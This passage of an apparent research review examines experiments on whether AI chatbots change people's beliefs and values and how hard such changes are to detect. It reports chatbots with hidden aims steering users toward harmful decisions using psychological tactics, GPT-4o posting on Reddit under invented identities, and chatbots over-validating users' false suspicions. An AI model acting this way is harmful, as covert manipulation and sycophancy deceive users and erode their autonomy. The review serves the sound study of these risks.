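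AI may also persuade well because people argue with it less. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. They often assumed that an AI has no real opinion or has a fixed one, so they saw little point in trying to change it. This can't fully explain Hackenburg and colleagues' results, because their participants did not know whom they were talking to, although some may have guessed. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest a related explanation, that long, rapid messages leave people less time to think of objections.

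If AI persuades people with facts, much of its effect probably comes from changing their beliefs. Someone who hears 37 claims about a policy and reports learning a lot has presumably changed some of her beliefs, and a list of statistics gives her no obvious reason to care about different things.

But facts can move people in other ways. Suppose a chatbot argues for more spending on ambulances and gives a man a dozen figures about patients who died while waiting. He may not have known how many had died, in which case his beliefs have changed. Or he may have known roughly, and the figures only kept his attention on people dying alone, so that those people mattered more to him that evening. He may also have ignored the details and reasoned that anyone with so many arguments must have a good case. That also changes his beliefs, but correcting any one of the figures would not undo the change.

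None of the political experiments tested for these possibilities, so they count as mixed under the working rule. The conspiracy experiments remain the best evidence that AI can change beliefs themselves.

### Appealing to a value without changing it

Persuaders also try to connect their case to something the listener already cares about. For example, a chatbot might try to win support for a carbon tax from a farmer who wants above all to leave good land to his children. If it persuades him that the tax will keep his soil from drying out, it has appealed to one of his values but changed only his belief about what the tax would do. He cares about the land as much as before, and his support would disappear if he learned that the tax would make no difference to his soil.

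To change the value itself, the chatbot would have to make him care more about the land, or less about something that competes with it, such as this year's income. So an experiment in which arguments about values persuade people does not show that AI changed their values, unless the researchers also measured those values.

Experiments so far have not clearly shown that appeals to values or stories change attitudes more than facts do. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, human persuaders reported relying more on stories, the other person's values or careful listening than on information in 71% of their conversations. These conversations were no more persuasive than the rest. But the persuaders chose their own approach, and may have turned to stories when facts were failing. The *Levers* experiments are more informative because the researchers assigned the models eight different strategies,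 and supplying information worked best.

### From opinions to signatures

Supplying information was not the most effective way to get people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. An AI talked with each person for about seven minutes and tried to get them to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition.

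People who had talked with the AI about the petition were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign it than a control group in the first experiment, and 19.7 points more likely in the second. But the versions of the AI that increased support for the petition most were not the ones that got the most signatures. The correlation between the effect on support and the effect on signing, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. Neither correlation was statistically significant.

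Information again changed attitudes more than most approaches did, but it was the least effective of the eight strategies at getting signatures, adding 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act added 21.2 points, getting them to agree to small steps and then larger ones added 20.6, and combining all the strategies added 23.7.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. They are based on only 15 groups in one experiment and eight in the other. In the second, the effects on signing also ranged only from 16.2 to 23.7 points, so there was little variation for attitudes to predict. And because the correlations compare groups, they don't show whether a person whose attitude changes becomes more likely to act. Costello and colleagues compared individuals in their experiment on social media posts and found moderate correlations, of 0.41 and 0.34, between how much someone's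 belief changed and how much their willingness to post changed.

A further analysis, which the researchers call exploratory, may explain the pattern. Attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing increased mainly among those who already did. Someone who has long opposed nuclear weapons may need to hear that a signature could do some good, which is a belief about p, or she may only need someone to ask her and walk her through signing. She does not need new facts about the weapons or new values. Asking does not clearly belong to either channel, because it gets people to act on beliefs and values they already have. An experiment that records only attitudes would miss this effect.

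Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had their AI compete with professional fundraisers for Save the Children, whose firm had raised £824,297 for the charity. Each participant had a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence and the fundraisers by about 7 pence. The AI did this by giving concrete facts about what a donation achieves, so information about the results of an act can affect behaviour. When the researchers gave people another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the conversations with the AI nor those with the fundraisers had a detectable effect on what they gave.

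### From the laboratory to ordinary use

Participants in every experiment described so far were paid to sit down and concentrate. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) describes an experiment much closer to ordinary life. Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single conversation in which an AI openly tried to persuade them.

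Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36. These effects were equivalent to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. With roughly a thousand people in each group, the stealth effect may be due to chance. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger AI persuasion poses to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users to argue about politics.

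This is the best evidence available on covert persuasion through everyday use, but the two effects were not measured on quite equal terms. The open conversation came after the ordinary use, so its effect was presumably fresh when Kalla measured it, while some of the stealth arguments were probably weeks old. Since the other effects faded quickly, this could explain part of the difference. People may also have rarely brought up the policy. If so, the stealth effect was small more because the AI had few chances to make its arguments than because people resisted them, and it could be larger on subjects that users raise every day, such as their health or their families.

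In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) explains the gap much as Kalla does. People in experiments volunteer their attention, trust the AI by default, and probably don't hold their views very strongly, or they would be less willing to take part. Outside experiments, most people never start the conversation. In the 2026 US midterms, one campaign that used chatbots to text voters reported that only 1.7% replied. If all of them had then had a conversation as effective as Kalla's open one, about 360 of every 100,000 people contacted would have changed their answer to a policy question.

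Tadepalli also points out that Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising in those elections and then did worse than the polls had predicted. This is weaker evidence, because advertisements differ from conversations, polls can be wrong for many reasons, and the Republicans might have done even worse without the advertising.

Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, similarly calls persuasiveness the easy part. He says it is difficult to get someone's attention and harder to change a view they already hold. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 for each voter won over, compared with $100 for traditional methods. That saving would be useful to a campaign, but modest given that AI beats world champions at debate.

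Linch agrees that real effects look small, but describes a case that suggests they could be larger. OpenAI had found that GPT-4o wrote more persuasive arguments than about 78% of the people on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users invite others to challenge their opinions. Researchers in Zurich then secretly used the same model to post on the forum, where it was more persuasive than about 98% of users. It invented identities, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. Ethical rules normally prevent experimenters from using such lies, so laboratory results may understate how persuasive a dishonest AI could be with a willing audience.

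The forum fits the attention explanation, since its users had come there to have their minds changed. The need for attention also limits influence over values at least as much as influence over beliefs, so the gap between the laboratory and ordinary use doesn't by itself make either channel safer. Some people already give chatbots their attention without being paid to. Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent users of AI were harder to persuade. If that holds outside the laboratory, the people most at risk may be those who consult a chatbot only occasionally, about something important, and believe what it tells them.

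## Experiments in which AI changes values

Psychologists were trying to change people's values in laboratories long before they could use chatbots. *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* (Russo et al., 2022) reviews 25 such experiments, published between 1998 and 2019 and all based on Schwartz's theory of values. Most tried to make people care more about benevolence and universalism. Values generally changed, with small to medium effects on average.

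The methods were often simple. In one experiment, students ranked their values, saw an invented ranking attributed to their peers, and wrote about why their peers might have ranked the top value so highly. That value became more important to them and the opposing values became less important, as Schwartz's circle predicts. In another, bicultural students in China gave more weight to personal values such as achievement and independence after seeing ten pictures of Western culture, and less after seeing pictures of Chinese culture.

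Just asking people why a value matters to them can change how important they say it is. The psychologist Gregory Maio suggests that many values are like truisms. People rarely have to defend a value that everyone around them shares, so they have few arguments ready when someone questions it. In two experiments, people who read a message attacking equality then rated equality less favourably and were less confident in their rating. If Maio is right, it might be easier for a chatbot to argue against a widely shared value than against a political opinion its user has often had to defend.

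*Convincing Yourself to Care About Others* (Arieli, Grant and Sagiv, 2014) tested the best-known of these interventions, which takes 30 minutes, on 142 students in three experiments. Participants read evidence about the benefits of helping others, ticked off helpful things they had done, described one of them, and wrote an essay to persuade others that helping matters. Afterwards, they rated benevolence as more important than a control group did and were more willing to volunteer. Russo and colleagues put the effect at 0.53 standard deviations immediately afterwards, enough to move an average person ahead of about 70% of the comparison group, and at 0.43 after four weeks.

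A chatbot could easily lead someone through the same exercises, but the exercises targeted beliefs as well as values. Students read that helping is good for the helper and that people are more helpful than most of us think. Both are factual claims, and a student who believed them might rate benevolence higher because it now seemed more useful or more normal. Benevolence may also be unusually easy to change. *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits* suggests that the values people hold most strongly are usually the most stable, but that benevolence may be an exception.

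There are other reasons not to expect too much. Most of the participants in the 25 experiments were students, only two experiments checked whether the change lasted, and Russo and colleagues warn that failed attempts may never have been published. *Do Values Change After Major Life Events?* (Pop and David, 2026) combined 35 studies and found effects of about 0.5 standard deviations for deliberate interventions, based on only six samples for benevolence and universalism and three for power, achievement and hedonism. The effects of education were smaller, between 0.2 and 0.3. Half an hour in a laboratory is unlikely to change people more than a university course does, so the interventions probably showed larger effects because most were measured while they were still fresh in people's minds.

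### Moral judgements after five minutes with a chatbot

Teng and colleagues, in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, ran a similar experiment with AI. They recruited 53 young adults through the University of Hong Kong and showed each eight short descriptions of questionable behaviour, such as a manager promoting his relative despite her poor performance, or a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. For each description, participants rated how immoral the act was, from 1 to 9, and how much punishment it deserved, then talked to a chatbot for five minutes and gave both ratings again.

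In four of the eight conversations, the chatbot discussed the act and secretly tried to change the participant's rating of how immoral it was. It argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5, for severity if it was below 5, and in a random direction if it was 5. In the other four, it chatted about something harmless, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. About two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight acts again.

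| What the chatbot did | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for severity (26 people) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Talked about something else (47 people) | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

The persuaded ratings differed significantly from the original ones both times. Teng and colleagues say the effect grew stronger over the two weeks, but the small differences between the last two columns could easily be due to chance.

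The effect on punishment was weaker. Arguments for leniency did not significantly change how much punishment people wanted. Arguments for severity did not significantly increase it right after the conversation, but had raised it from 3.2 to 4.3 two weeks later. A measure combining both directions showed a modest effect at first and none two weeks later.

Participants rated the persuading chatbot about as likeable and convincing as the one that talked about cats and dogs. Teng and colleagues conclude that people did not notice the attempt to influence them. The ratings are only indirect evidence for this, because a person can notice that a chatbot is arguing for something and like it just as much.

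### How much of the change was persuasion

The chatbot nearly always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, but extreme ratings tend to move that way anyway, an effect called regression to the mean. Someone who gives an act an 8 may be in an unusually harsh mood, and is more likely to give it a lower number next time than a higher one. The bottom row of the table can't rule this out because it averages high and low ratings together, so it would hardly change if the high ones fell and the low ones rose.

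Teng and colleagues test for regression to the mean in a supplement. They split the control ratings into those that started above 5 and those that started below it, and compare each group with the persuaded ratings that started on the same side. During the five-minute conversations, the persuaded ratings changed significantly, while neither group of control ratings did. The difference was clear for severity (p = 0.008) and only just significant for leniency (p = 0.045). So regression to the mean doesn't seem to explain the immediate effect, perhaps because people could still remember the number they had just given.

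The two-week result is much less secure. Between the second and third ratings, the high control ratings fell significantly, while the ratings that the chatbot had already lowered stayed roughly the same. Teng and colleagues treat this as evidence that the persuasion lasted, but the control ratings may have fallen to the same level without the chatbot. Suppose two sets of ratings both start at 7.5. The chatbot lowers one set to 7.0, where it stays. The other set stays at 7.5 at first, then drifts down to 7.0 over the next two weeks. These invented numbers fit the reported pattern, even though the conversation makes no difference to the ratings after two weeks.

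Excluding this possibility would require comparing the total change from the first rating to the last with the same change in matched control ratings, and the paper does not report that comparison. It does report that a general index of persuasion was still higher for the persuaded ratings after two weeks, but the index has the same problem. It counts a fall in a high rating as successful persuasion if the chatbot argued for leniency, but as a negative change if the chatbot talked about cats.

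Even the immediate effect may not come entirely from the chatbot's arguments. People gave one group of ratings after thinking about the act for five minutes, and the other after thinking about pets for five minutes. Thinking longer about a case may make people less extreme about it, whichever way they are being pushed. A better experiment would choose the direction at random for every rating, so that the chatbot sometimes had to make a harsh judgement harsher. It would also include a chatbot that discussed the act without taking a side.

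### Whether a new verdict is a new value

Suppose a participant first gives the manager who promoted his relative an 8 and later gives him a 6. She may have come to care less about fairness at work. But the one-sentence description leaves out nearly everything about the case, and the chatbot was instructed to bring up things like the person's motives, the pressure he was under, what he might not have known and whether the harm could be undone. She may now imagine that the manager's boss forced him to do it. In that case, she cares about fairness as much as before and has changed her mind only about what probably happened.

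Under the working rule, a changed moral judgement counts as a changed value unless a change in factual beliefs explains it. Such an explanation is quite likely here, but nobody measured what participants believed about the cases, so the result is mixed. The punishment results also fit a change in values rather badly. If participants had come to care less about fairness, we might expect them to want less punishment for unfair acts, but they did not clearly do so. This is only weak evidence, because people have other reasons for wanting punishment and the study was small.

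It would have helped to test for carry-over to a case that the chatbot never mentioned. If the participant really cares less about fairness, she should also be more lenient towards a professor who gives his nephew a better mark. The conversations about pets could not show this, because each was paired with a different kind of act and Teng and colleagues did not look for carry-over between them.

### Conversations that were not meant to persuade

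Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, measured people's values directly and used chatbots that had not been told to change them. They asked 200 American adults to write advice about three real dilemmas, adapted from Reddit posts, in which the poster's interests conflicted with other people's. One poster had been offered a better job in another city but had a partner who liked the city where they lived. Another wanted to become a personal trainer, but his stepfather insisted on law school. The third had agreed to rent a place of his own two hours away, although his family depended on him for half the rent and for the care of a younger sibling.

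After each piece of advice, participants read 19 short descriptions of people with different priorities and rated how similar each person was to them, from 1 to 6. Rahman and colleagues combined the answers into a score for personal focus:

(4 × openness to change + 3 × self-enhancement) / 7 − (5 × conservation + 5 × self-transcendence) / 10

Each term is the person's average rating for one part of Schwartz's circle, weighted by the number of descriptions used for that part. Openness to change here covers independence, novelty and pleasure; self-enhancement covers power and achievement; conservation covers security, tradition and conformity; and self-transcendence covers benevolence and universalism. A score of zero means the person gives personal and social values equal importance.

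Nobody used AI for the first or third dilemma. For the second, three groups of 50 talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes before writing their advice. The instructions described the model as a thinking partner, "never telling them what to recommend and never settling it for them", and mentioned no values. A control group of 50 read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations already in the dilemma.

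Compared with the control group, personal focus rose by 0.43 points among people who talked with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini. These effects were 0.51, 0.46 and 0.37 standard deviations, about as large as those of many experiments designed to change values. The shift disappeared after the third dilemma, on which everyone spent about six minutes. The differences from the control group then ranged from −0.06 to +0.08, and none were significant.

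The shift came mainly from people giving higher ratings to the self-enhancement values, power and achievement. Their ratings for benevolence and universalism, which measure concern for others, changed little.

Rahman and colleagues suggest that the conversations made certain values temporarily more active without changing people's general priorities. A value affects a decision only if it comes to mind, and recently used ideas come to mind more easily for a while. If a chatbot spends ten minutes helping a user list what a better job would offer, ambition will probably be on her mind when she answers questions about herself. Once she has thought about a different problem without the chatbot, ambition is no longer on her mind. In the rule p × B > C, B rises for a few minutes and then returns to its usual level.

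This explanation fits the timing well, but the experiment did not test it against others. Talking with a model took a median of 3.7 minutes longer than reading the fixed text and demanded more effort, so some of the shift may have come from extra thinking about the dilemma. It is also unclear why the conversations favoured personal values. Rahman and colleagues point to other research in which language models expressed values typical of rich Western countries. There is only suggestive support for this from the earlier experiment, in which ten pictures of Western culture had an effect of similar size and direction (0.40 standard deviations).

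New information about a stranger's job offer should not make someone describe herself as more ambitious, so changed factual beliefs probably don't explain this result. That makes it better evidence that AI can influence people through their values than anything in Teng and colleagues' study, although it concerns momentary priorities rather than lasting values. Its effect on behaviour is unknown. Participants reused words and ideas from their conversations in their advice, but Rahman and colleagues did not score whether the advice favoured personal interests. Even a temporary shift could matter a lot if a user resigns from her job before it fades.

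### People's own values in the persuasion game

Moore and colleagues also inferred from their persuasion game that o3 had probably changed how people weighed the outcomes. This inference is doubtful because o3's advantage was nearly as large when people played with assigned values. The researchers also based it on people's choices and did not survey them again after the conversation. Before playing, people answered a survey about how much they wanted each outcome to increase or decrease, but in 224 of 422 games the target's initial choice did not match those answers. The researchers had to exclude these games, which left only 41 with o3.

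In ordinary conversation, it is hard to separate changing someone's beliefs from changing their values. For example, o3 told a target that tight safety controls often hide problems. Moore and colleagues read this as an attempt to reframe the target's values, but it is a claim about what safety controls do. A target who accepted it might want fewer controls precisely because she still cared about safety. Most outcomes in the game are similar, since people usually want faster development or tighter controls for the sake of something else.

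The researchers could have checked whether weights had changed by asking people to rate the outcomes again and to say what each outcome would lead to. A person who cares less about controls but still believes they prevent accidents has probably changed her values. If she no longer believes they prevent accidents, at least part of the change is in her beliefs.

### Writing with a biased assistant

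An AI can also influence people by suggesting the next words as they write, without arguing with them. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an experiment in which Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. These participants were twice as likely as people without an assistant to write a paragraph supporting that side, and significantly more likely to say afterwards that they agreed with it.

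Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, found in two experiments with 2,582 people that biased autocomplete suggestions shifted participants' attitudes. The topics included standardised testing, the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports a shift of about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, even when people did not accept the suggested text.

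These are changes of attitude, so they count as mixed. But the studies suggest a way to change values without new facts. People sometimes work out what they think from what they just said or wrote, and Arieli and colleagues used an essay for much the same reason. An assistant that helped someone write such an essay could influence which values that person defended.

The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Rahman and colleagues note that an interactive assistant changed attitudes more than the same suggestions did as fixed text, which suggests that the act of writing matters. But if attitudes shifted even among people who rejected the suggestions, reading them must also have had some effect. Researchers could learn more by giving people a values questionnaire instead of asking their opinion on the subject they had just written about.

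### Comparing how easily beliefs and values change

Whether beliefs seem easier to change than values depends on how the change is measured. In the previous section, the most persuasive model raised belief in a conspiracy theory by 23 points out of 100. Rahman and colleagues' score can run from −5 to 5, so a rise of 0.43 is only about 4% of the range, which makes beliefs look far easier to change. Measured in standard deviations, however, the same rise is 0.51, slightly more than the 0.36 that Kalla found for a single openly persuasive conversation about policy, so beliefs no longer seem easier to change.

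Neither measure gives a fair comparison. Few people use the ends of a values questionnaire, so a small part of its range can represent a large change for a person. A standard deviation depends on how much the participants differ. Teng and colleagues report an immediate effect of 1.58 standard deviations for severity, three times Rahman and colleagues' largest. But all the ratings in that comparison started in the lower part of the scale and therefore varied little, and dividing a change by a small spread makes it look large.

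Another difference is that the AI in the conspiracy experiments was trying to change a particular belief that people were already unsure about, whereas Rahman and colleagues' models were not trying to change anything. It is unknown how far those models could shift someone's priorities if they did try, or how long such a shift would last.

The evidence that AI can change beliefs is much stronger than the evidence that it can change values. In experiments with thousands of people, AI has changed particular beliefs in a chosen direction within minutes. The evidence on values comes from one study of 53 people, whose verdicts may have changed because of what they imagined about each case, and one of 200 people, whose priorities shifted for a few minutes. These two studies make it plausible that a chatbot can easily change which values someone draws on while deciding. They give little reason to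 think it can change what a person cares about in general as easily, although the older 30-minute intervention suggests that this may not be very hard either.

A direct comparison would need to test both kinds of influence in one experiment, with the same model, the same amount of time and the same decision at the end. Suppose participants discuss a campaign to save a local hospital with one of three versions of a chatbot. One version argues only that the campaign is likely to succeed. Another adds no facts and tries to make people care more about the patients. A third discusses the hospital without trying to influence people either way. Each participant then decides how much of a cash bonus to give to the campaign, so both effects are measured in money.

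The researchers would also have to check that each chatbot had changed only what it was meant to. To measure beliefs, they could ask people how likely the campaign is to succeed. Values are harder to measure, because someone who rates patients' welfare at 6 does not necessarily care twice as much as someone who rates it at 3. But the researchers could ask people how much they would give if the chance of success were 10%, 20% or 50%. If the second chatbot had worked, people who used it would give more than the control group at each of these chances. If only the first had worked, people would give about the same as the control group, because the question tells them what chance of success to assume, whatever the chatbot had led them to believe.

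## Which kind of change is harder to detect

Outside experiments, a change in someone's beliefs or values goes unrecorded unless somebody notices it. The person herself, an outsider who reads the conversation, or a researcher who surveys a whole population might notice, and each has different evidence. They may also want to know whether the person has changed, whether an AI changed her, or whether the change was for the worse. Beliefs and values differ most in how hard that last question is to answer.

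### The argument from checkability

A simple argument suggests that harmful changes of value are harder to detect:

- An observer can check a belief against the facts and find out that it is false.
- There are no facts against which to check a value.
- Harm is harder to detect when there is nothing to check.
- So harmful changes of value are harder to detect than harmful changes of belief.

The claim about beliefs is true of the forest and the scrubland, since anyone can go and look. But many of the beliefs that have moved people most are harder to check. Nobody can check what happens to a martyr after death. A Hutu farmer in 1994 had no good way to find out whether his Tutsi neighbours were part of a secret plot. The young men of Bulambika saw bullets kill their friends and could still believe in the spell, because they could attribute any death to a broken rule.

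Beliefs that people form with chatbots can be just as hard to check. When Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations that might distort a user's picture of reality, the most common subject was what another person thought or felt. If a chatbot assures a man that his former girlfriend still loves him, it has made a factual claim, but he may never learn whether it is true. Other users believed that someone was watching or persecuting them, and took every technical glitch or coincidence at work as further proof. The chatbots mostly agreed too readily with what users already suspected and rarely invented facts, so a fact-checker looking for fabrications would have missed most of the problem.

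Even when a belief is easy to check, a person who is sure of it has no reason to check it. Still, events can expose a false belief without anyone looking for the error, as when the Xhosa believers found out that the dead had not risen. If someone has come to care less about her friends, no event will prove her wrong.

The claim about values is too strong as well, because an observer can compare a person's values with her earlier ones. If Ben says in January and again in June how much he would give up for the patients at his local hospital, a difference between his answers is evidence that he has changed, and collecting it doesn't require an expert on hospitals. But the comparison can't show whether the change was bad for him. To judge that, an observer needs some standard other than the facts.

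### Which standard to judge a new value by

Suppose Nadia talks to a chatbot about her work most evenings for a year. By the end, she cares much more about achievement and much less about her friends.

Her earlier self would probably have been dismayed. A person's earlier values are good evidence that something changed, but poor evidence that the change was wrong. If we always judged by earlier values, every change of values would count as a harm, including the change in a man who grew up despising another ethnic group and stopped.

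Nadia is pleased with the change and thinks she used to waste her evenings. Her approval is weak evidence too, since someone who prizes achievement will be glad that she came to prize it, and a more thorough influence would leave her even more satisfied. Regret would be more informative, because it would be a good reason to think something had gone wrong.

Another possibility is to compare Nadia with the person she would have become without the chatbot. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) discusses two such proposals for recommender systems, the programs that choose which videos or posts to show people. In one, the system serves the preferences a user would have if she had never used it. In the other, the system is penalized for changing her preferences in ways that a random selection of content would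 not.

Ashton and Franklin object that people welcome some of these changes. One of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, so a system that changed his taste would do him a favour, even though it would not have changed otherwise. There is also a practical difficulty, because nobody can observe how Nadia would have changed without the chatbot. A control group can show only how people change on average without it.

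Franklin and colleagues think an observer has to know what people want to want (meta-preferences) and how they want their wants to form (preference-change preferences). Nadia may like the idea of becoming more ambitious. She may be happy for a chatbot to argue her into it, but not if its maker has secretly instructed it to keep her working. This seems the best available standard because it can separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones. Even if there is no fact about how much friendship should matter, an observer can check part of this standard, such as whether the chatbot had secret instructions.

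It has serious limits, though. Nadia may not have thought about how a chatbot should affect her ambitions until after it had affected them. Her meta-preferences, meaning her wishes about her own wants, may also conflict, and Franklin and colleagues accept that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong preference. Ashton and Franklin expect meta-preferences to be fairly stable. A nearby fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy, although a serious illness might change that wish. But they warn that a system could change a user's meta-preferences first, which would make the later change in the user's preferences look legitimate. They don't know how easy this would be.

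Some philosophers would ask instead what Nadia would want if she had full information, no pressure and plenty of time to reflect. Franklin and colleagues point out that the choice of those conditions is itself a meta-preference, so the test is not neutral. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge when they are emotional, and they would choose different conditions.

### What the person notices

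People often fail to notice either kind of influence. A false belief feels like a true one to the person who holds it, and participants in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* liked the persuading chatbot about as much as the harmless one.

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 233 people made hypothetical decisions about money or about emotional problems, such as how to handle a conflict. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. Some participants consulted a neutral chatbot, and others consulted one with a hidden aim of steering them towards a harmful option. One version of the manipulative chatbot also had a list of psychological tactics to use. In the emotional decisions, people switched to a harmful option about 42% of the time after talking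 to a manipulative chatbot, compared with 13% after talking to the neutral one. In the financial decisions, they switched about 60% of the time with a manipulative chatbot and roughly a third of the time with the neutral one.

Most people thought the chatbot had helped them. The table shows how many said so, and how many mentioned signs of a hidden motive.

| Chatbot | Found it helpful (money) | Found it helpful (emotional) | Mentioned a hidden motive (money) | Mentioned a hidden motive (emotional) |
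|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 97.5% | 87.1% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Hidden aim | 86.8% | 86.4% | 13.2% | 8.1% |
| Hidden aim and tactics | 78.9% | 75.6% | 28.9% | 9.7% |

Sabour and colleagues did not ask about motives, so other participants may have had suspicions they didn't mention. People were more suspicious in decisions about money, which fits the argument from checkability, since a claim about a product is easier to question than advice about a quarrel. But the two sets of decisions differed in many other ways, and the experiment did not measure whether anyone's values had changed.

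How much people like a chatbot is a poor warning sign of changes in either their values or their beliefs. Rahman and colleagues had participants rate the AI on seven measures, including its likeability, intelligence and trustworthiness. Together, these ratings explained only 7.5% of the variation in how far people's values shifted, which could easily be due to chance. Sharma and colleagues examined a separate set of conversations that users had rated. Users gave a thumbs-up to about 80% of them, and to an even larger share of those in which they seemed to have adopted a false belief.

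People may have an advantage in noticing changes in their own values because they can remember caring about other things. Nadia might realise that she hasn't called her friends for months. A person with a false belief has no such memory if she never held the true one. But even if Nadia notices the change, she might attribute it to growing up and not suspect the chatbot.

### What a reader of the conversation can see

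An outsider with a transcript can check its factual claims and look for flattery, threats or moral pressure. But the transcript usually doesn't show what the user believed or cared about beforehand, or whether she left with a different view. This makes even changed beliefs very hard to detect.

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026) introduces PUPPET, a framework and dataset of 1,035 conversations between people and GPT-4o. Each participant chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing or whether companies can be trusted with personal data. Before and after the conversation, they rated a related statement from 0 to 100, for example that investing more money is generally beneficial even when the risk is high. Some versions of the chatbot had a harmful hidden aim, such as encouraging unnecessary spending, some had a helpful one, such as pointing out cheaper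 options, and some had none.

The researchers then applied four published methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion, which produced nine scores for each conversation. Eight had no detectable relationship with how far the person's belief had moved. The ninth, a general rating of how persuasive the chatbot was, had a correlation of only 0.137 with the size of the change.

As Shen and colleagues say, the detectors can still be useful for their intended purpose, which is to find manipulative language. But people can resist manipulation and can be persuaded by honest arguments, so a company that relied on such a detector would learn little about whose beliefs had changed.

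Language models did better when the researchers gave them the transcript and the person's first rating and asked them to predict the second. Correlations between the predicted and actual changes ranged from 0.38 to 0.46. Even the highest correlation accounts for only about a fifth of the variation, and that model's predictions were off by 14 points on average. Information about the person's background and personality did not consistently help. Part of the error may be unavoidable, because people can move a slider by several points for no particular reason. The four models were fairly old by 2026, and newer ones might do better.

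Shen and colleagues did not measure values, so their results can't show whether a changed value is even harder to detect in a transcript than a changed belief. Rahman and colleagues' experiment suggests that it could be. The conversations in that experiment shifted people's priorities on average, but a reader checking them for lies or pressure would probably have found little to object to.

### Looking for harm in 1.5 million conversations

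Sharma and colleagues made the largest attempt so far to find both kinds of change in ordinary AI use. They distinguish three ways an AI can leave a user worse off, and for each they separate the potential for harm from harm that seems to have occurred. Language models, not people, read the conversations to protect users' privacy. A small model discarded clearly irrelevant conversations, such as routine programming, and Claude Opus 4.5 classified the rest.

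| | Reality distortion | Value-judgement distortion | Action distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes wrong | The user's beliefs about the world are inaccurate | The user's judgements of good and bad do not fit her own values | The user's actions do not fit her own values |
| What creates the potential | The AI confirms or supplies false claims | The user hands moral judgements to the AI | The user hands value-laden decisions to the AI |
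| Conversations with moderate or severe potential | 7,200 | 7,883 | 13,172 |
| Evidence required for actual harm | She says she is convinced of something false, or acts on it | She adopts the AI's judgement and later regrets or disowns it | She acts on the AI's guidance and later regrets it |
| Conversations with actual harm | 0.048% (about 720) | None found | 0.018% (about 270) |

Severe potential was rare for all three. Reality distortion was the most common, at 0.076% of conversations, and the other two were each above 0.01%. When the potential concerned value judgements, users typically asked whether they had been wrong or whether a partner was treating them badly. The AI replied with verdicts such as "toxic" or "you deserve better", and users rarely pushed back.

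The bottom row rests on very different standards of evidence for beliefs and values, so it does not show that AI distorts beliefs and leaves values alone. A user who told Claude that it had opened her eyes to a false conspiracy theory counted as a case of reality distortion, but one who said the same about a new moral view counted only if she later regretted it and blamed the AI.

The definition also leaves out the most complete changes of value. If a chatbot changed a user's deeper values as well, her new judgement would fit those values and she would have nothing to regret. Under the classifier's instructions, a new moral view counts as genuine learning if the user adopts it thoughtfully and feels it is her own. That is often right, but it relies on her approval after the change, which the AI may have produced.

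Still, the need for regret can't be the whole explanation. Action distortion also required regret, and the researchers found about 270 cases, roughly 2% of the conversations with moderate or severe potential for action distortion. At the same rate, there would have been about 160 cases for value judgements.

One possible reason for the difference is that people often regret an action quickly. Users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, got a bad reaction, and came back to say "it wasn't me". Someone who adopts a harsher opinion of her husband may not get a comparable reaction for months. Another possibility is that the classifier for value-judgement distortion doesn't work well. Sharma and colleagues refined the classifiers for reality and action distortion on a few real examples, but could find no example of value-judgement distortion to use. The remaining possibility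 is that AI really does distort value judgements less often.

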